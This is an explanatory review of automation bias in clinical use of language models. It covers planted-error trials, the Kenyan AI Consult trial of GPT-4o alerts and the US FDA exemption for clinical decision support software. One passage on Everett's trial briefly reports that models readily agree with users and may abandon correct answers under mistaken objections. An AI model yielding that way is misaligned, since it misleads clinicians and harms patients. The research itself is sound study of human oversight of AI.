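*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which researchers deliberately gave some physicians wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could choose whether to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

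| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the advice in the second group was right. If those physicians matched the first group on the three cases with right advice, they averaged about 62% on the other three, both for the reasoning score and for the top diagnosis. The journal summary service NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably even larger among those who read the wrong advice.

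The estimate of 62% could also be too low. A physician who spotted one planted error might have become suspicious and rejected correct advice on another case. That would have lowered her score on the unaltered cases too, and the wrong advice would account for less of the overall drop.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians who received flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Suppose, roughly, that they would have scored 75% unassisted, like the American doctors in Everett's trial. Correct advice would then have raised their scores by about 10 points per case and wrong advice would have lowered them by about 13, so they would do better without the AI only if it was wrong in over 40% of cases. GPT-4o's real error rate on such vignettes is probably much lower. But at an error rate of 10%, one patient in ten would still get a worse diagnosis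 than her doctor would have made alone.

The trial also cannot show what the training achieved, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 25. We can conclude only that 20 hours of training does not eliminate the loss, even when physicians are free to ignore the AI.

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give half of each group flawed advice. With 44 trained and 44 untrained physicians, and scores that varied as much as in the Pakistani trial, they could estimate the course's benefit to within about 8 points. A trial of that size could detect a course that prevented most of the drop in scores caused by flawed advice, but probably not one that prevented a quarter of it.

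The content of a course may matter as much as its length. Learning to write better prompts helps a doctor get good answers from a model, but it does not teach her to recognise bad ones, and might make her trust the model more. Goh's trial provides only weak evidence that practice helps. Physicians who used ChatGPT more than once a month scored 5 points higher with it than without it, while less frequent users gained nothing. However, the confidence interval for the frequent users ran from 7 points lower to 16 points higher.

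### Why a fluent diagnosis is hard to check

A radiologist can check a spot that software has marked on a mammogram by looking at it, but a written diagnosis takes longer to check. Suppose a language model reads the notes on a breathless 60-year-old woman and suggests pneumonia, citing her cough, her slightly raised temperature and a shadow on her chest X-ray. The findings may all be accurate, and she may still have a blood clot in her lung. To discover this, her doctor has to think of a clot without prompting from the model, look for evidence it did not mention, such as a swollen leg, and perhaps order a scan. This is most of the work of diagnosing her from scratch, which the software was supposed to reduce.

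*Black Box Warning* gives the example of a doctor who follows a model's advice and starts HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal (fungal) infection. Starting HIV treatment is usually good advice, so the recommendation doesn't look wrong. The doctor would catch the mistake only if she knew this exception or looked it up.

Other errors are easier to catch. In Everett's trial, GPT-4 classified a patient's temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as a fever, although the official American threshold is 100.4 °F. One physician noticed the error because the vignette included the temperature, and the model corrected its answer as soon as the physician objected. This correction is only limited reassurance, because these models readily agree with their users and might also abandon a correct answer when a physician's objection is mistaken.

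Thorough checking also takes a lot of time for each model error. If a full check takes five minutes and the model is wrong in one case in ten, a doctor who checks every case spends an average of 50 minutes per error. AI has not clearly saved doctors the time needed for these checks. Wang and colleagues found three studies that measured time, and clinicians took an average of 0.4 minutes longer with a language model, with a confidence interval from about 4 minutes faster to 5 minutes slower. In the studies of documentation, quality improved when clinicians used AI, but the rate of factual errors remained at roughly 26% to 36%.

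*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, found that most had seen a language model give incorrect information, contradict itself or invent a reference. Most also insisted that the decision remained theirs, and one said they would never simply adopt an AI's answer. Yet some described fluent, plausible answers as persuasive, and three recalled a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced. The trainees thought the danger was greater in general practice, because it covers so many conditions and a doctor often has no colleague nearby to ask.

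It is uncertain whether fluency is what misleads doctors when an AI makes a plausible-sounding error, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". Radiologists made mistakes when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, and the Pakistani physicians might likewise have made the mistakes they did if the AI had given them a wrong diagnosis in two words. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis either alone or with a paragraph of reasons.

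### Learning from results

Doctors might get better at catching an AI's errors if they could learn from their patients' outcomes where it goes wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. A label that supposedly came from an AI classed each patient as highly or less sensitive to a new drug, but the experiments used no language model or other real AI. After deciding whether to give the drug, the physician immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

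Recovery rates were the same for every label. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues treated the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

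| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment choices made the AI's error harder to notice. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who noticed only that more of the "highly sensitive" patients recovered would think the AI had been right, although she had caused the difference by treating more of them.

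In the second experiment, physicians could discover that the drug was useless only by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. The average physician left six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison. But she left about 19 of the others untreated, and around 13 of those would have recovered anyway. That was fairly strong evidence against the drug, but physicians still rated its effectiveness for these patients at 47.

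Some of this error probably has nothing to do with AI. In both experiments, physicians rated the drug at just under 70 for the favoured patients, close to the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many may have reported how often the drug seemed to work, without considering how many patients would have recovered without it. This would not explain why ratings were about 20 points lower for patients with the other label, even though the drug worked equally well for both groups.

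Physicians who considered the AI less reliable followed its labels about as much as those who trusted it, and general attitudes to AI made no significant difference either. Telling doctors to be more sceptical may therefore do little unless they also have a practical way to test the AI's output.

The task was artificial, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians had no medical knowledge to draw on, because the disease did not exist. They may have assumed that someone had validated the classification, in which case following it was reasonable, at least at first. No group saw the same labels from a human expert, so the experiments cannot show whether AI carries more authority than an expert would.

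These physicians, however, learned the result of every decision within seconds, and feedback in ordinary practice is usually much worse. A doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may hear nothing for months, or the patient may go to another hospital. If these physicians could not detect a useless classification after 60 patients, doctors in ordinary practice are unlikely to learn from experience alone which cases a language model handles poorly. As with the sepsis alert, someone would have to add up the results across many patients.

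### Explanations and confidence signals

There is only weak evidence that an AI's explanations of its answers help clinicians spot faulty reasoning, although developers often propose them for this purpose. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% when they saw its prediction. When they also saw a map of the parts of the scan that had influenced the prediction, it was 88.5%, an increase that was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so this small gain might have come from seeing the scans again.

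Studies can also make explanations look more useful than they are by leaving out the AI's mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading the explanation would have scored perfectly. An explanation protects patients only if it makes doctors more likely to accept correct advice without also making them more likely to accept incorrect advice.

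Explanations may increase trust in general. The imaging review also describes a study that compared three types of explanation with 118 non-experts. Participants best understood, and were most satisfied with, explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the AI to reach a different conclusion. They also trusted the AI more when given these explanations, which would be harmful whenever the AI was wrong.

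Language models can give reasons for almost any diagnosis, including a bad one. Goh and colleagues suggest asking the model to point out findings that do not fit the proposed diagnoses. Everett's comparison table did something similar by listing the evidence against both the AI's diagnoses and the doctor's. This seems more promising than a one-sided explanation, because contrary evidence takes a doctor the longest to find. But the same model writes both the diagnosis and the criticism. If it misses the connection between a swollen leg and a clot in the lung when making the diagnosis, it may well leave the leg out of the criticism too. A trial with planted errors could show how often the criticism exposes them.

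Another proposal is for the software to show how confident it is in each answer, so that doctors know which ones to check. Everett and colleagues hope that future systems will do this, provided the stated confidence is well calibrated. Suppose a model advises on 100 patients, makes 10 errors and marks 20 of its answers as uncertain. If eight of the errors are among those 20, a doctor who checks only the uncertain answers could catch most of the errors in a fifth of the time it would take to check all 100. If the errors are spread evenly, only two are among those 20, and the doctor is less likely to check the other eight because they aren't marked as uncertain.

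Confidence signals could therefore help or harm, depending on how well the model is calibrated for the doctor's patients. In Everett's trial, GPT-4 sometimes recommended different diagnoses when different doctors entered the same vignette. The researchers considered this a flaw, but software could use it to produce a crude confidence signal by running each case several times and warning the doctor when the answers disagreed. This would not catch an error that the model made every time.

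### Newer models

The trials by Goh and Everett used GPT-4, and the Pakistani trial used GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced both models with newer ones, and there is much less evidence on how physicians perform with those.

The result with planted errors is more likely to carry over to newer models than the scores for unaltered advice. Those scores depend heavily on the model's accuracy, so a better model would probably help doctors more than GPT-4 did. The result with planted errors depends less on the model, because the researchers chose the mistakes and measured how physicians responded to them. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but there is little reason to think that doctors would be better at noticing them. The remaining errors may even be harder to catch if they occur mostly in unusual cases that doctors also find difficult.

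It is also uncertain how well these results apply to real patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most of the studies reported benefits when clinicians worked with AI, but that they usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

One trial with real patients looked for signs that physicians were copying a language model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to identify which notes came from physicians who had the chatbot's help, and could do little better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that physicians were not adopting its output directly. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes as a whole would have looked much the same if physicians had accepted a wrong suggestion in a handful of cases. To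 find those cases, researchers would have to judge individual decisions, as a trial of a language model in Kenyan primary care has done.

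## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care

AI Consult is a program that checks clinicians' notes while they treat patients at Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. It uses GPT-4o, the OpenAI model also used in the Pakistani trial. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* had already found that language models outscored clinicians on written cases in Rwanda, but written cases don't measure whether patients recover. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether AI Consult helped patients. Reviewers gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool, but the trial did not show that their patients did any better.

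### How the tool works

Penda's clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They are licensed to diagnose and prescribe independently, although they are not physicians. Kenya relies on them because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri said her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to ask.

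*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI Consult works. The clinical officer types into the electronic record as usual, with separate fields for the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and drugs. Whenever she moves to the next field, AI Consult sends GPT-4o everything she has entered so far. A long prompt contains Kenyan guidelines, details of what Penda's clinics can offer, and examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

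A green tick means the model found no problem. The clinical officer can open or ignore a yellow bell. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she does not have to follow its advice. If she changes her notes, the model checks them again. Patients never see the interface, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

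The clinician therefore decides first, the software flags any problem it finds, and she then judges whether the alert is right. Njeri gave an example in which this worked well. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, until a yellow alert flagged his high heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. The alert was unusually easy to check, because the heart rate was already in her notes and listening to his chest took only a moment.

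### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software recorded alerts without showing them. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know that the study involved AI, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

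In the main study period, from March, the panel found, in relative terms, 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. The panel thought that nearly half of patients seen with the tool still received treatment that was wrong in some respect.

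Two reviewers rating the same visit often disagreed about whether the treatment contained an error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance. This probably does not explain the result, because random disagreement tends to hide a real difference. A more serious concern is that the reviewers saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490. A clinician who examined a child thoroughly but wrote little could look worse than one the software had prompted to write more.

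Korom and colleagues found larger reductions in treatment errors when they had OpenAI's own models rate the notes. They acknowledge that this may be because the clinicians had been getting feedback from a similar model and had learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

The study's backers also had an interest in a good result. OpenAI funded it, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis, and 17 of the paper's 18 authors worked for OpenAI or Penda. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the work as a way to close the gap between what its models can do and how people use them. The researchers released their analysis code but withheld the patient data for privacy reasons.

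### Getting clinicians to respond

The tool made little difference at first. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the final check of at least one part of the notes was still red. The share started at 35% to 40% in both groups, although only one group could see the alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made about 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

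Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software was often too slow. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, so a patient might already have gone to collect her drugs by the time the alert appeared. Penda made the software faster, sent colleagues to coach clinicians, and told each clinician how her left-in-red rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

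Penda started coaching within a few weeks of improving the software, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The rankings may have encouraged some clinicians to edit their notes until the red alert disappeared, without changing the patient's care. The coaching did not reach everyone, and the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

The share of visits in which the first check was red also fell, from 45% to 35%, among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them. That would be upskilling, the opposite of the deskilling that the Polish colonoscopy study seemed to find. But clinicians may have learned only how to write notes that the software would not flag, and the researchers did not test them without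 the tool.

### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, five about patients in the group without the tool and seven about patients in the group with it. One patient died in each group. The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The software was running hidden from the clinician and had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

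An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died in the group with the tool. The tool had produced several red alerts that recommended giving oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so no one knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

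Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. A red alert before a death is weak evidence by itself, because nearly half of all visits began with one. These cases are stronger evidence because several alerts pointed to the right problem.

In three other cases in the group with the tool, it failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have taken. The review found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. But it covered only incidents that staff had reported, and they might not have noticed if bad advice made a patient slightly worse.

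### The randomised trial

The trial ran at all 16 clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group they were in. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failure.

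Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinician and clinic, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Public accounts of the trial differ because the University of Birmingham gave the unadjusted rates, while Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant.

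Adjustment can reverse the result because the clinics supplied different shares of the patients in each group. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the tool group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the tool group's and 13% of the control group's. If patients at Zimmerman were sicker than those at Pipeline, the tool group could have more failures even if the tool helped. The table shows how, using two invented clinics.

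| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

In each invented clinic, the tool reduces failures by a quarter. The combined failure rate is still higher with the tool because three-quarters of the patients treated with it are from Clinic A, where failures are more common. An adjusted analysis compares patients mainly within the same clinic, which avoids this problem.

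Adjusting for the clinician works differently, because each clinician in the trial either had the tool or did not. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 200 patients of one clinician provide less information than 200 patients spread across ten. The unadjusted rate does not account for this, so a few busy clinicians with unusually bad results could raise it a lot. The adjusted analysis gives those clinicians less weight. The trial's article does not report failure rates by clinic or clinician, so it is unclear which adjustment mattered more.

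The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not show a benefit because its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The unadjusted figures do not show harm either, since a difference of 0.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The change in direction after adjustment is a concern because it means the estimate depends on how well the statistical model corrected for the uneven groups.

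The trial is fairly reassuring about common harms. In the tool group, 14 patients died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the software. Agweyu and colleagues point out that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

### Better notes but similar outcomes

The Kenyan panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes. All three differences were statistically significant. If the panel had approved 70% of treatment plans without the tool, for example, an odds ratio of 1.7 would mean it approved about 80% with it.

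These improvements may not have reached patients partly because there were few failures to prevent. About 98% of the control group recovered without one. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13% in the earlier study. In the article, they partly attribute the trial's limited precision to a lower failure rate than expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed. On the same assumptions, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a 23% reduction. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's leaders, told Michigan Public that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference.

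Most of these patients also had illnesses that get better with or without the right treatment. In the 2025 study, reviewers found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only about 4% of the patients Penda reached by phone said they were not feeling better a week later. If the tool prevents 70 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as that study suggests, and one error in 20 would have led to a treatment failure, the tool would prevent three or four failures per 1,000 patients. That would be worthwhile at four US cents per patient, but the trial could not have distinguished it from no effect. The most likely explanation for much of the gap seems to be that few treatment errors change whether a patient recovers.

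Two weeks may also be too short to see the benefit of diagnosing a chronic disease, but the trial measured some of these diagnoses directly and found no improvement. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those they assessed without it. They started treatment in 17% of the new cases with the tool and 24% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Longer follow-up would be unlikely to show fewer strokes if clinicians were not finding or treating more high blood pressure.

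The tool may also have improved clinicians' notes more than their care of patients. Besides blood pressure, the researchers found no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for fever, gave malaria drugs without a positive test, or recognised malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest improvement. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, so the tool seems to have changed some prescriptions.

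Another difficulty is that patients sometimes return for reasons other than bad care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who reviewers thought had received inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate drugs. A mother who expects an antibiotic for her child's cold may go to another clinic if the clinical officer correctly refuses to prescribe one. If she instead returned to Penda because the child was still coughing, the trial could have counted the visit as a treatment failure.

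Some clinicians in the control group may have already learned from the tool, which would make the trial underestimate its effect. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, with about the same number of clinical officers. Unless the researchers kept the same groups, roughly half of the control clinicians had probably just spent weeks using the software.

The tool cannot help a patient if the clinician ignores its advice. The trial added no incentives to use the software, although the 2025 study suggested that coaching and rankings mattered.

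### A thousand red alerts

The Kenyan panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The table combines the two sets of judgements, using counts from a diagram in the article by Agweyu and colleagues.

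| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Clinicians rejected unsafe advice in 17 of 42 cases (40%) and followed it at least partly in the other 25. They also rejected 22% of the safe advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well. In the model of review described earlier, this would put *d*, the chance of catching a wrong output, at about 40%, though with only 42 unsafe cases the true figure could be between about 27% and 56%.

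Because safe advice was much more common, clinicians rejected 206 safe suggestions and only 17 unsafe ones, or about 12 to one. The rejections may still have done more good than harm, since avoiding one dangerous dose could matter more than missing a dozen follow-up plans, but the trial did not compare the harm that each would have caused.

The panel judged the clinician's response to the alert justified in only 28.4% of cases, mostly because clinicians rejected good advice or followed it only partly. According to the same diagram, the panel approved of 180 of the 195 responses that followed the advice fully, 86 of the 573 that followed it partly, and 18 of the 232 that rejected it. Most of the red alerts at Penda were sound, unlike the Epic sepsis alerts, so false alarms cannot explain much of the failure to follow advice.

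But the panel's standard may have been too strict. Advice can be safe and appropriate without being important, and Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful only about half the time, though seldom wrong. Acting on them also takes time. The median visit in the 2025 study lasted 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it, although the trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups. A clinician with a full waiting room might reasonably order the urgent test and skip the rest of the advice, and the panel would count that as only partly following it.

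The panel also worked from the written record. A clinician may know that a drug is out of stock, that the patient cannot afford a test or that a mother has already tried the recommended treatment, without writing any of it down. Some of the 716 unjustified responses would probably seem more reasonable to someone who had been in the room. One clinician in the 2025 study complained that the software gave red alerts for injections even after the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

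*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) audited an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 cases from 2024 in which clinicians had requested advice. The reviewers considered the advice harmful in 115 cases, and in 67 of those (58%) at least part of it appeared in the clinician's final notes. Clinicians thus rejected 42% of the harmful advice, close to the 40% in the trial. The audit reports that they took up beneficial advice only 22% of the time.

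The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians prefer bad advice to good. The audit counted harmful advice as adopted if any of it appeared in the final notes, but counted beneficial advice only if it reduced a risk that reviewers had found in the original notes. Some of the harmful advice also endorsed a mistake the clinician had already written down, so leaving the notes unchanged would have counted as adopting it. In the table of red alerts, which gives a fairer comparison, clinicians accepted safe advice somewhat more often than unsafe advice.

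Neither the audit nor the trial's review of alerts linked clinicians' responses to patient outcomes across all cases, so it is unknown how many treatment failures clinicians could have prevented by following the red alerts, or how many they did prevent by rejecting bad ones. Researchers could test whether more compliance would help by randomly assigning some clinicians who have the tool to receive coaching, then comparing patient outcomes between the coached and uncoached groups.

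The 1,000 alerts also exclude every mistake that the software missed. In the 2025 study, reviewers found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the software's final treatment rating was green. Penda added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert would appear. The tick saves time, but it may also discourage clinicians from rechecking their plans, which could lead to omission errors like those in the prescribing experiment. The silent version of the software produced the same ratings but hid them from clinicians. Comparing errors after visible and hidden green ratings would help show whether the tick made clinicians less careful, but Korom and colleagues do not report that comparison.

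## The United States exemption for software that advises clinicians

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software with a medical purpose. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support (CDS) software from the legal definition of a device because clinicians can check its advice. Developers of this "non-device CDS" do not have to show the FDA that it works before selling it to hospitals.

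Software qualifies for the exemption only if its developer makes it possible for clinicians to review the basis of its advice, but no one is required to check whether clinicians do so.

### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, printed in the U.S. Code, excludes a software function only if it meets four criteria:

1. It is not for acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
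2. It is for displaying, analysing or printing medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is for supporting or giving recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is for enabling that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the intent is not for her to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

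A program that warns doctors about drug interactions is a simple example. It reads a list of prescriptions, not a scan, and shows its warning to the doctor. If it also links to the official drug label, she can check the warning herself.

All four criteria concern the software's intended purpose. None limits how often the software may be wrong or requires evidence that clinicians catch its errors. Software could therefore qualify even if both *e* and *d* in the model of review described earlier were unknown.

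Congress gave the FDA a way to bring excluded software back under regulation. The agency must find that using the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish its evidence and a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also consider whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice. But the FDA can act only if it learns of the danger, and developers of excluded software don't have to send the agency any evidence before selling their product.

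### How the FDA reads the criteria

The statute does not define a "pattern" or mention single recommendations, risk scores or urgent decisions. The FDA has explained its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) and its replacement of the same name (2026). Neither document is legally binding, but they show developers which products the FDA intends to regulate.

| Issue | 2022 | January 2026 |
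|---|---|---|
| "Pattern" (criterion 1) | Multiple, sequential or repeated measurements | The same, but separate readings such as vital signs at routine visits generally don't count |
| Medical information (criterion 2) | Information that clinicians normally discuss and whose relevance they accept | Information used in care, if accepted sources support its relevance |
| Single recommendation (criterion 3) | Device | Device, but unenforced if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
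| Risk score (criterion 3) | Device | Unenforced in some examples, such as a score for future heart disease |
| Time-critical decision | Fails criteria 3 and 4 | Fails criterion 4, and in some examples "3 or 4" |
| Disclosure (criterion 4) | Inputs, logic or methods, data and validation | Similar, but in detail suited to the user and with the most useful information first |

Lawyers disagree about how much the new guidance changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. The guidance makes a considerable difference to software that gives one recommendation, but very little to software that reads scans or raises urgent alarms.

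The new wording on patterns mostly clarifies the old rule. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and it acknowledges a continuum between them. Under both versions, software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings fails the first criterion, while software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests can pass. Under the 2026 wording, a developer can more confidently use blood pressures from several clinic visits.

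The guidance on risk scores changed more. In 2022 the FDA treated any probability or score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which failed the third criterion. The 2026 version omits that statement. In it, the FDA also states that it does not intend to enforce device requirements against an example program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software remains regulated if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or adds genetic data without established relevance to the recommendation.

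The FDA also removed two examples of device software, one that identified patients with possible opioid addiction and one that recommended a specific chemotherapy drug based on a diagnosis and biopsy. It added an example of non-device software that identifies patients who fall within the approved uses of a chemotherapy drug. It did not replace the opioid example, so the status of that kind of software is less clear.

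Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* describes the guidance as more flexible on urgent decisions because the FDA removed most of its language on them from the third criterion. This probably changes little in practice, because under both versions of the guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth criterion, and failing any one criterion makes software a device. The National Law Review noticed that a reference to time-critical decisions remained under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. The FDA deleted a reference of this kind when it reissued the guidance on 29 January.

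The FDA recommends that developers state whom the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. Developers may instead use another method that lets clinicians review the basis for the software's advice. In 2022 the FDA recommended a summary of the software's logic or methods, but it now recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes a much stronger emphasis on usability and on avoiding information overload. That is sensible because a busy doctor is more likely to read a short summary, but it may omit the detail that would have revealed a mistake.

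### What the FDA wrote about automation bias

In both versions of its guidance, the FDA defines automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system" and mentions errors of both commission and omission. The agency treats software for urgent decisions as a device because in an emergency "there is not sufficient time for the user to adequately consider other information".

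In 2022 the FDA also used automation bias to justify its rule on single recommendations. It argued that, compared with someone who sees a list, "the user is more likely to accept a single output as correct". The 2026 version leaves out this argument and moves the discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion.

The FDA did not explain the omission or cite new evidence that single answers are safe. The original argument was plausible, but a list offers little protection. In the Swedish eardrum experiment, the invented AI gave probabilities for several diagnoses and still misled many participants.

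### Excluded software and unenforced rules

If software meets all four criteria, the FDA cannot regulate it as a device unless it issues an order of the kind described above. The FDA considers software that recommends one antibiotic to be a device because it fails the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is called enforcement discretion, and the statute expressly preserves the FDA's power to use it.

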